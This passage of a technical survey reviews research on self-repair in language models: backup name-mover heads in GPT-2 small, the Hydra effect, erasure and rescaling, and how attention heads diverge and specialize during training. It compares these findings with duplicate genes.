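The backups' response therefore supports the answer. But freezing eight heads chosen by AtP* GradDrop, none of them a known backup, caused an even larger loss, 1.36. A large loss shows that the frozen heads matter after the ablation, but not that they are dormant copies of the name movers. A frozen negative head, for instance, would keep suppressing the correct name.

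### Evidence from other models and tasks

Backup heads are known only for this circuit, so Gong and colleagues had to test their method differently elsewhere. They tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of random tokens repeated once. Induction heads help a model continue such a sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. In each model, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads their method ranked highest.

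This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the four induction heads along with ten random heads. In five of the eight models, it also did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads. But AtP* GradDrop did about as well on average without removing anything first.

The test is weaker evidence for backups than the results on GPT-2 small. It measures total damage without subtracting the damage from removing the ten heads alone, so an important head can score well even if it is not a backup. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this score agreed only slightly with ranking them by how much they helped after an ablation. The comparison used four kinds of primary heads, and the average correlation was 0.12.

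Redundancy that shows up only when components are removed together also occurs in networks other than GPT-2 small. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse and sort sequences. Removing certain early components together did 14 times as much damage as would be expected from their separate effects. Gradient-based estimates ranked the redundant components too high in these networks but tended to miss the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

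### Comparison with duplicate genes

In a removal test, the name movers and their backups look like two genes that can cover for each other. Removing the primary name movers, which contributed 2.52 to the model's margin, reduces that margin by only 0.28. If the pair had completed subfunctionalization, the margin would have fallen by the full 2.52.

The primary name movers suppress their backups, much as the human gene *RPL22* suppresses its paralog *RPL22L1*. Neither backup therefore needs a separate mechanism to detect failure.

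*RPL22* and *RPL22L1* descend from one gene, but there is no evidence that the name movers and their backups descend from a common head. Comparing the weights of two heads is the nearest equivalent to comparing the sequences of two genes. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) developed a measure for this in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, and it identifies known relationships between heads in this circuit. But similar weights would not establish common descent, since training can push separate heads towards the same solution.

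Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that on more general text, backup name movers sometimes move names even while the primaries are intact. When they gave the backups the input that the primaries normally receive, the backups began to move names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same cue, and in the indirect-object task the primaries usually respond first.

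This could explain why training does not erase the backups. If a head were dormant on all training text, the loss would not depend on its weights, and any weight decay would gradually shrink them. A head that moves names in some sentences still receives updates that maintain this ability, so it can also move names in other sentences when the primary heads fail. Krakauer and Nowak's model preserves a backup gene for a similar reason, because the gene also has a function of its own.

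Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can look redundant when tested on a narrow set of text. The primary and backup heads may even partly specialize in moving names in different kinds of sentence. To show this, researchers would need to find text on which removing the backup heads hurts performance even when the primary heads remain.

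Wang and colleagues suggested a different cause, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A backup would be useful whenever dropout disabled a primary head. This resembles the other condition in Krakauer and Nowak's model, where frequent failures during an organism's lifetime allow selection to preserve a spare gene. Dropout cannot be necessary for all of the self-repair, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Testing whether the backup name movers depend on dropout would require training the same model with and without it.

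Retraining could also show whether such backups arise regularly or by accident. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with five versions that Stanford researchers trained from different random starting weights. In one Stanford version, McDougall and colleagues had already found a head that opposed the correct name less after they ablated the name movers. Unlike the negative heads in the original model, it attended equally to both names before the ablation, so the two models seem to compensate in similar but not identical ways.

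## Self-repair in larger language models

The backup name movers belong to one circuit in a small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly made up for the loss by contributing more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost.

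### Direct and total effects

The researchers used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One example is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they measured how much each layer affected the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's effect on the logit in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit. A transformer computes its logits by summing the outputs of all its layers, rescaling the sum and multiplying it by a matrix, so each layer's share is easy to calculate if the rescaling is held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. They ablated a layer by substituting its output on 15 other prompts from the collection.

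If a layer adds 2 to the logit directly, ablating it should lower the logit by at least 2, and by more if later layers also depend on its output. But in most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find the reason, the researchers remeasured the direct effect of every later layer after the ablation and added up the changes. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of only about 0.6. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, attention layer 20 grew in importance while the other attention layers hardly changed.

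Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. This percentage does not measure how much of the logit was restored. Almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers rather than other attention layers. The feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

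The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout or any other method that randomly disables layers, so the Hydra effect does not require dropout. Copy suppression does not require it either. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

### Single heads on general text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on general text, in models that included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. For most of their measurements, they chose the 2% of tokens on which a head had its largest direct effect. They defined

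self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has offset 60% of the loss.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the original loss, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

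Their measure covers only what a head adds directly to the next token's logit. A head that mainly supplies information to later heads may have almost no direct effect, so the measure is of little use for judging whether anything can replace that head. The result can also be negative if later components work worse without the head.

### Three ways to recover a lost logit

Self-repair can happen when a later head takes over the ablated component's work, as the backup name movers do. It can also happen when a component that was lowering the correct token's logit lowers it less. McGrath and colleagues call the original lowering "erasure" when it counteracts what an earlier component wrote.

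Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron subtracts nothing. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, so self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer. After they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

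Erasure can also give a misleading result in the removal test described earlier. In the example, ablating the head does 0.3 of damage, ablating the neuron raises the logit, which counts as −0.7 of damage, and ablating both does 0.3. The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 − (−0.7) = +0.7, the same sign as for a backup. Ablating the later component alone distinguishes the two cases, because the answer improves only if that component is an eraser.

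The third way involves no head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. A head that favours the correct token often writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing it shrinks the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds,

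change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss.

Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in a head of Pythia-160M that has no attention or feed-forward layer after it, and found that ablating it still produced self-repair. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each percentage to between 0% and 100% before averaging, because the raw values were too extreme to average. They regard the result as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise estimate.

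| Mechanism | What changes after the ablation | Does another component do the lost work? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A later head writes more of the answer | Yes |
| Reduced erasure | A later head or neuron opposes the answer less | No |
| Rescaling | Normalization amplifies what remains | No |

Of the three mechanisms, only takeover resembles a duplicate gene covering for its paralog. The other two could let a network recover well from ablations even if it had no redundant component that might diverge.

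### How the balance changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all three mechanisms on the indirect-object task in six Pythia models. They weakened or removed the heads that retrieve the correct name until those heads had lost about 0.8 of their direct contribution to the margin between the two names. They then measured how much of the recovery came from reduced suppression by copy-suppression heads, from changes in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and from rescaling. The table gives their results for four of the models, rounded to two decimal places.

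| Model | Contribution lost | Recovered through less suppression | Recovered through other components | Recovered through rescaling | Remaining fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The two smallest models recovered completely, with slightly higher margins than before, but in different ways. Pythia-410M mostly stopped suppressing the correct name. In Pythia-1B, suppression did not weaken, and one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention. Two models can therefore be equally robust even if one has a real backup and the other has almost none.

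Pythia-12B recovered only about a third of the loss, partly because it had less suppression to lift. Copy suppression normally removed an amount equal to about 25% of the margin in the smallest model and 5% in the largest.

The largest model still had protective heads. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their normal outputs to stop them reacting, the margin fell by a further 0.30. Yet the net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07. The researchers suggest that some heads' responses cancel those of others, but did not test this.

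These results come from one task and one training run per model size. Size is also unlikely to be the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the logit on factual prompts, whereas Pythia-6.9B recovered about a third of its margin here. The two studies also differed in their tasks and in what they ablated. However, self-repair also declined with size without ablation in another model family, OPT. When Gupta and colleagues stored the retrieval heads' weights at low precision in these models, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest.

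Rescaling recovered 15% of the lost contribution in Pythia-410M and 6% in Pythia-12B, less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. The difference may be due to the narrower task, or to the way they capped each percentage.

### Self-repair as a side effect

McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against losing a head looks like a waste of parameters, because a trained model never loses one in ordinary use. Self-repair may instead be a side effect, either of the ablation or of something the network does anyway.

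Ablation can create combinations of internal values that no real text would produce, and training gives a model no reason to handle them sensibly. Rushing and Nanda suspect that this explains some apparent self-repair. Their clearest example is rescaling, particularly when researchers replace a head's output with zeros, which tends to shrink the residual stream most.

Comparing different kinds of intervention can also make a network seem to repair itself. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes artificial networks in which several parts carry the same signal. Replacing any one part's output with its output on a different input reverses the network's decision, but deleting any one part from the weights does not. These networks have no repair mechanism, so a mismatch between two measures may not indicate self-repair. This does not explain away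 the Hydra effect, because McGrath and colleagues observed the later layers changing.

There is also evidence that the disturbance alone does not explain compensation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

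Much of the opposition between layers that ablation removes is present during normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones). When they weakened a layer's output, the next layer opposed it less, almost in proportion. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. They suggest that layers add possible features of the text and the next layers remove the wrong ones, but they did not test this idea.

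Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer an explanation in which self-repair is a side effect of gating. In many recent models, each feed-forward neuron has a gate that controls how much of its input passes through. A closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the input, so a neuron that writes in roughly the direction it reads subtracts a little of that direction. Together, these leaks across thousands of neurons shrink an average direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46% per layer. Removing an earlier layer's output also removes the subtraction, which looks like compensation.

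If later layers removed particular mistakes, they should oppose the previous layer's output more than other material. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the next feed-forward layer opposed that output slightly less than it opposed the previous layer's output for a different token. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative leak. The similarity between neighbouring layers rose from −0.18 to +0.02, while a control model with normal gates stayed at −0.17. Removing the leak raised the model's loss from 2.72 to 2.89.

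This is strong evidence that leaking gates cause the opposition between neighbouring layers in that model. Such gates do not explain erasure in general, because GPT-2 and Pythia lack them, and McGrath and colleagues describe ordinary two-layer feed-forward networks in their Chinchilla model. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced the opposition to active neurons that write against the direction they read. They measured opposition in general, not the recovery of a particular answer, so a few neurons might still selectively suppress specific tokens.

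*Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and attributes self-repair to fixed connections that are at work before any ablation. Its experiments used four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied this signal from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons or similar small parts, contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

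contribution = a + γλ.

For example, with a = 0.1 and a slope of γ = −0.3, a unit contributes −0.2 normally, +0.1 when the signal is neutral and +0.4 when it is reversed. The unit opposes the verdict under the normal signal and supports it under the other two, with no switch that detects a failure. Of the 68 units, 52 had negative slopes. Because the signal stayed within the range it takes on real statements, the response did not depend on abnormal internal values. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses that the researchers checked, though reversing a signal does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

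The straight line is good evidence against an emergency switch, but it does not show that all self-repair is reduced opposition. In the study, a counterweight is any unit with a negative slope. A backup head that normally contributes a little to the answer, and contributes more as the primary heads' signal weakens, would also have a negative slope, even though it always supports the answer and does the same work as the heads it replaces.

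### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation of why a later head can take over the work of an ablated one. Under this hypothesis, many layers make small improvements to a running prediction, rather than each performing a fixed step in a long chain. Several heads in different layers may therefore be able to do the same task. The earliest one to receive the cue does the task and leaves a signal that it is complete. If researchers ablate that head, the cue remains but the signal is missing, so a later head does the task. On this view, training favours improving the prediction wherever it is still wrong, and backups arise without any pressure to survive damage.

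Some heads do respond to their own output in this way. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's input, the head contributed less, and the reduction grew with the amount added. Other heads contributed more. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that some kinds of head, including induction heads, did not seem to undergo self-repair. Iterative inference may therefore describe only some tasks.

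Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines transformers that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped a middle or late layer, the remaining layers recovered much of the performance, which suggests that the layers do overlapping work. Skipping an early layer usually did lasting damage. These results fit gradual refinement in the later layers, but they do not show whether the layers respond to a signal that a task is complete.

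Gupta and colleagues tested the connection more directly in Pythia. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the backup heads' input but left it in place for the rest of the model. The backups hardly responded, and some contributed slightly less. They became more active only when the retrieval heads' output was removed everywhere. If the backups receive a signal that the task is complete, it probably reaches them through other components rather than directly from the retrieval heads.

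### Failures during training

McGrath and colleagues conjecture another origin for takeover. Gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which they call "natural dropout", and this would do less harm to a network in which other components can fill in. Such failures would play the same role as developmental errors in Krakauer and Nowak's model. Testing the idea would require finding components that fail during training and showing that these failures lead to backups.

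Research on damaged inputs bears on the idea indirectly. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences, using only undamaged ones, then tested them on sequences in which some numbers had been replaced with wrong ones. With 40% of the numbers replaced, their ten-layer model still gave the right continuation half of the time. After further training on sequences in which half of the numbers were wrong, it reached the same accuracy with 90% replaced and did almost as well as before on undamaged sequences.

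A network can therefore tolerate a kind of damage that was absent from its training, and training with that damage can make it more tolerant. By analogy, self-repair would not require components to fail during training, but such failures could strengthen it. The analogy is limited because Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input as a different problem from recovery after an ablation. They also trained their models with 10% dropout, which disrupted the networks internally even though the inputs were clean.

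The recovery did not seem to depend on special repair heads. Garg and Beck made four to eight of the eight heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over the available tokens. On average across layers, accuracy on damaged sequences stayed close to its earlier level.

Further training can also change self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) follows head 9.9, one of the primary name movers in GPT-2, as the model is trained on the indirect-object task. Self-repair after ablating this head increased steadily until an abrupt change later in training. The researchers suggest that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit produced more backup heads, but they did not separate these causes.

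## Attention heads that begin alike and specialize during training

Most research on backup heads and self-repair has examined fully trained networks, so it shows that heads overlap but not how the overlap arose. The claim that many heads are redundant goes back to two studies from May 2019, in which researchers pruned heads from transformers and ran the networks without them.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off one head at a time in an English-to-French translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence. Only eight of the 96 heads significantly changed translation quality when removed, and four of those removals improved it. Most layers also worked about as well with one head as with all 16. An exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder, which writes the translation, to the encoder's output. Reducing that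 layer to one head lowered the model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by more than 13 points from 36.

Heads that could be removed individually without harming the model could not all be removed together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model, starting with those they estimated to matter least, quality held until about 20% had been removed and then fell sharply. For BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, the limit was about 40%.

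Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went much further by letting the network adjust. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model a gate, then continued training with a penalty on open gates. Removing 38 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. The heads that lasted longest had recognizable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. Because the encoder kept learning, these heads could take over work from the removed ones. The result shows how few heads a network can manage with after retraining, but the other 38 may have been doing something before it.

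Later work, such as the research on backup heads in GPT-2 small, undermined the inference that a removable head is useless. Researchers also began to follow heads through training. Michel and colleagues had already pruned a smaller translation model after each epoch, or pass through its training data. In the first two epochs, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so all heads were about equally important. Differences in importance developed as training continued, and from the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score.

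### Surplus induction heads

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, no feed-forward layers and no dropout. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorize them.

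The network solved the task with induction heads. Some heads in the first layer copy information about each token to the next position, so the position of a label also records which character came before it. An induction head in the second layer uses this record to find the right label to copy.

For a long time, the network only guessed between the two labels in the sequence, with an accuracy of 50%. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, and many became strong induction heads. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest.

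| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the weaker heads | Almost unchanged |
| All except Head 3 | About 98% |
| Head 3 alone | About 98% |
| Head 2 alone | 75% |

Head 3 and the other seven heads can therefore stand in for each other. Removing either lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. Removing both would leave the network with no induction heads, so it should do no better than guessing, a loss of about 50 points. The interaction would then be roughly 50 − 2 − 2 = +46 points, as expected when each can back up the other.

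However, these heads are all in the same layer, so none of them changes its output when another is removed. Each raises the score of the correct label, and accuracy depends only on whether that label scores highest. Once Head 3 has made it the highest, the other heads hardly affect accuracy.

Heads that look redundant when researchers measure accuracy still affect the training loss. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, cuts the loss on that token from 0.010 to 0.001. Training therefore continues to reward these heads, whereas natural selection does not preserve a spare gene that adds nothing to fitness.

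The first layer also has surplus heads, three of which pass on the previous token. Removing these three one at a time suggests that only one matters, but each can support at least one of the strongest induction heads when the rest of the first layer is turned off.

To find out whether the network needed several induction heads to learn the task, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head switched on throughout, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy, but the abrupt improvement came later than in the full network. With Head 3 and any one other head switched on, the network learned almost as fast as with all eight.

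The extra heads therefore helped the network learn sooner, although the finished network could work without them. Part of the benefit may come from having several random starting points, since some are closer to a working induction head than others. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and emerged first in the full network, as if the heads were competing to reduce the loss. But Head 1, the second to emerge, was the third slowest when trained alone, so Head 3 may have helped it. Across five sets of starting weights, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger, though the correlation was loose.

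This benefit ends with training, so removing heads from the finished network can't reveal it. Surplus heads may also improve the final result on harder tasks. In preliminary experiments, Voita and colleagues found that a translation model pruned after training scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than one trained from the start with the smaller number of heads.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the later heads specialize in the sequences that Head 3 gets wrong. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If the other heads had learned to cover those failures, they should have been more accurate on them than on the full set, but they were less accurate. Head 5, for instance, was right on 56% of those sequences and 65% of all sequences, which suggests that the sequences Head 3 failed on were harder.

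A narrower test partly supported the idea. The researchers forced each head to attend to the correct label, so any remaining errors came from copying it. Most of Head 3's few errors involved two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 copied those two almost perfectly. The heads may have begun to divide the copying, but Head 3 made only 58 such errors, so the other heads had little to take over.

### Tracking heads as they diverge

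Ordinary text offers heads many more kinds of work. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the 16 heads of another two-layer, attention-only transformer as it learned to predict text. (George Wang led this study; the Wang of the name-mover study is a different researcher.)

Their measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. Consider all the settings close to the trained weights that raise the loss by less than a small amount t, and let V(t) be the volume they fill. The coefficient is

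λ = −log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches zero.

The coefficient λ is the number of times the volume of permitted weights halves when the permitted rise in loss, t, is halved. Suppose moving a single weight by w raises the loss by w². The weight can then lie anywhere between −√t and +√t. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the range shrinks less and λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on the weight, the range doesn't shrink and λ is 0. A hundred independent weights of the first kind give a total of 50. A high coefficient means the loss depends on a lot of detail in the weights.

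Wang and colleagues refined the measure so that they could vary the weights of one head while holding the rest of the network fixed, and could calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. They estimated the coefficient by nudging the weights at random and recording how much the loss rose on average.

The estimates rest on a theory that assumes the weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer, so the researchers trust the ranking of heads more than the values. The measure, like single removals, also cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Because the other heads stay fixed, both would have a coefficient of zero.

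The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training, then diverged according to the heads' eventual functions. Automatic clustering of the curves recovered the groups the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour. Among second-layer heads, those that carry out a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low coefficients, while those that had memorized many multigrams (common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps) ended with high ones.

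Two second-layer heads, 1:6 and 1:7, both became induction heads and had almost the same coefficient on general text by the end of training. On code, the coefficient of 1:6 was much higher. Removing 1:6 did the most harm to predictions of repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters, whereas 1:7 mattered more for patterns in ordinary prose. The two heads perform the same operation but partly specialize in different kinds of text.

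The heads' history doesn't match subfunctionalization, although the outcome looks like it. Head 1:7 formed several thousand training steps before 1:6. In subfunctionalization, 1:7 would first have handled both kinds of pattern and then lost some of its role in code. The results fit equally well with each head learning its own share from the start.

### A change of function in the first layer

The same network contains a clearer case of heads changing function. Early in training, heads in both layers separately memorized simple multigrams. Later, the first-layer heads began to forget some of these, and by step 50,000 the second layer was handling examples that they had handled at step 8,500. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first-layer heads had begun to supply information to the second layer, which used it to predict more complex patterns.

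Head 0:7 fits this account. Removing it disrupted one set of multigrams at step 8,500 and the matching of brackets and quotation marks at the end of training. Head 1:5, in the second layer, also specializes in this matching.

To test the connection, the researchers replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only in the input to head 1:5. On sentences with nested brackets, this increased the loss, starting at about the point in training when the first-layer heads seemed to change roles. On sentences without nesting, it had little effect by the end of training. Head 1:5 had therefore come to depend on the first layer for nested brackets, the harder version of its task.

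The sequence resembles the mosquito case, where *gooseberry* probably took over the function of *paired* while both genes were still active. In the network, both layers stored simple multigrams for a time, which may have allowed the first-layer heads to change roles. The experiment doesn't show that this overlap was necessary. The first-layer heads might have changed roles anyway, because helping with complex patterns reduced the loss more than storing simple ones. Preventing the second layer from learning the simple multigrams would help distinguish these explanations.

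### A model of how heads separate

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) built a model simple enough for equations to describe the whole course of training. Each sequence contains L tokens, each a vector of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal. The network has to find that token and return it.

In the simplest version, the signal combines two fixed directions in the D-dimensional space:

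signal = √ν₁ × (direction 1) ± √ν₂ × (direction 2).

Direction 1 always has the same sign, while the sign of direction 2 flips at random from one sequence to the next. The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set their strengths.

Each head has one trainable vector. It scores a token by multiplying the two vectors together entry by entry and adding up the results, then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The network averages the attention of all its heads. Its loss is the average over sequences of

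Σ (target − average attention)²,

summed over the tokens, where the target is 1 for the token with the signal and 0 for the rest. A head's alignment with a direction measures how strongly its vector points that way. Before training, every head's vector is random, so all alignments are close to zero.

In the common phase, the positive and negative appearances of direction 2 cancel out over many sequences, so only direction 1 gives the heads a consistent push. Every head receives nearly the same push, so they all align with direction 1 together. The time this takes, measured as the number of training steps multiplied by the step size, doesn't grow with D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, two heads, ten tokens and both strengths equal to 2, the heads had started learning direction 1 by a time of about 1.

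**The separation.** The heads have then reached a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but falls away in some directions, like the ground at a mountain pass. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two heads' alignments with direction 2. Near the saddle, with a weak average signal and small starting weights, the equations in the paper reduce to

change in loss ≈ a(x₁ + x₂)² − b(x₁² + x₂²),

where a and b are positive. If both heads lean the same way by x, the change is 4ax² − 2bx². If they lean opposite ways, the first term vanishes and the change is −2bx², which is always lower. A head that leans towards the positive form of direction 2 finds the token more easily when the sign is positive and less easily when it is negative. Two heads that lean opposite ways cover both cases.

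At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the slope of the loss is zero, so gradient descent stays there. It also can't separate identical heads, because swapping two heads leaves the loss unchanged on any set of training sequences, and heads with the same weights therefore receive the same update. The first difference has to come from the random starting weights. Once the heads' vectors differ, the random choice of training sequences can also push their alignments apart.

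Once a difference exists, the gradient enlarges it, and the larger it is, the faster it grows:

difference at time τ ≈ starting difference × e^(cτ),

where c depends on how steeply the loss curves downward at the saddle. A random vector's alignment with any fixed direction shrinks as 1/√D, so the difference has to grow by a factor of about √D before it is substantial. This takes a time of about

ln(√D) / c = ln(D) / (2c).

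With D = 10,000, the starting alignment is around 0.01 and has to grow about a hundredfold. In the simulation, the heads stayed together until a time of about 10, roughly ten times as long as they took to start learning direction 1. If c stayed the same, raising D to a million would make this growth last only 50% longer, because the alignment would have to grow about a thousandfold and the logarithm of 1,000 is 1.5 times that of 100. The common phase needs somewhat more than the order of D sequences, and the separation needs somewhat more than the order of D log D.

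Which head takes which sign is therefore random, but the loss gradient ensures that the heads separate. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that chance has little effect on when they separate if D is large. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, the separation time, divided by a version of ln(√D) adjusted for the size of the starting weights, varied less as D increased.

### More directions and more heads than needed

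When the signal contains several directions of different strengths, the heads first separate along the strongest, then reach another saddle, separate along the next strongest, and so on. Each separation can produce a sudden drop in the loss after a plateau.

With ordinary attention, each head learns a combination of directions rather than a single one. Two directions give four combinations, one for each choice of signs, and three give eight. Sagitova and colleagues also tried a form of attention that normalizes the scores across all heads together, so that a head with low scores can contribute almost nothing. Heads then tended to learn single directions. When the researchers trained the model to find handwritten digits among noisy images, ordinary heads mixed several digits, while the modified heads showed distinct ones. The division of labour among heads can therefore depend on how the network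 combines them, even when the data are the same.

An uneven division of heads can even out during training. In a run with eight heads, too many initially moved to one side of a direction, but some later crossed over and the final division was even. Such reversals are rare in duplicate genes, because a copy that has lost a regulatory element can't easily regain it. A head can cross because its weights change continuously and the gradient can push them either way.

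The number of heads that Sagitova and colleagues could prune without much loss was close to the total number of heads minus the number of directions in the signal, or about four with eight heads and four directions. When they pruned more, the versions whose heads could switch off deteriorated more than ordinary attention did. The heads in those versions were more specialized, so the network relied more on each one it needed.

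Surplus heads do some harm in this model. An ordinary head's attention must sum to one, so a head that doesn't detect the signal still attends to something and adds noise. Sagitova and colleagues point out that surplus components become harmless in the limit in another solvable model, in which transformers learn linear relationships from examples. Whether redundancy is harmful therefore depends on the task and the design of the network. Their own model has a single layer and no residual stream, so it can't produce backups in later layers or the kind of supporting role that head 0:7 acquired.

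### When heads differ without dividing the work

Specialization depends on the amount of data as well as the length of training. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and kept the version of each that predicted unseen text best. Heads that track grammatical relations didn't form when there was too little data, and appeared sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes.

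The researchers found the same pattern in a version of the two-direction model trained on a fixed set of N sequences. When the ratio N/D exceeds a critical value, heads specialize and the error on new sequences begins to fall faster. Weaker directions have higher critical values, so heads learn them one after another as the dataset grows. Some of the staged learning seen during ordinary training may therefore reflect how much data the network has encountered, as well as the time it needs to leave each saddle. The calculation relies on a standard but unproven assumption from statistical physics, though its results matched simulations in the cases the researchers tested.

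When this model is trained on little data with only a weak penalty on large weights, its two heads already differ, but only because each has fitted accidental features of the training sequences. Neither has learned a separate part of the signal. Different attention patterns are therefore poor evidence that heads have divided the work. Geneticists face a similar problem, since two gene copies can accumulate many sequence differences without dividing any function.

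### Neutral or adaptive?

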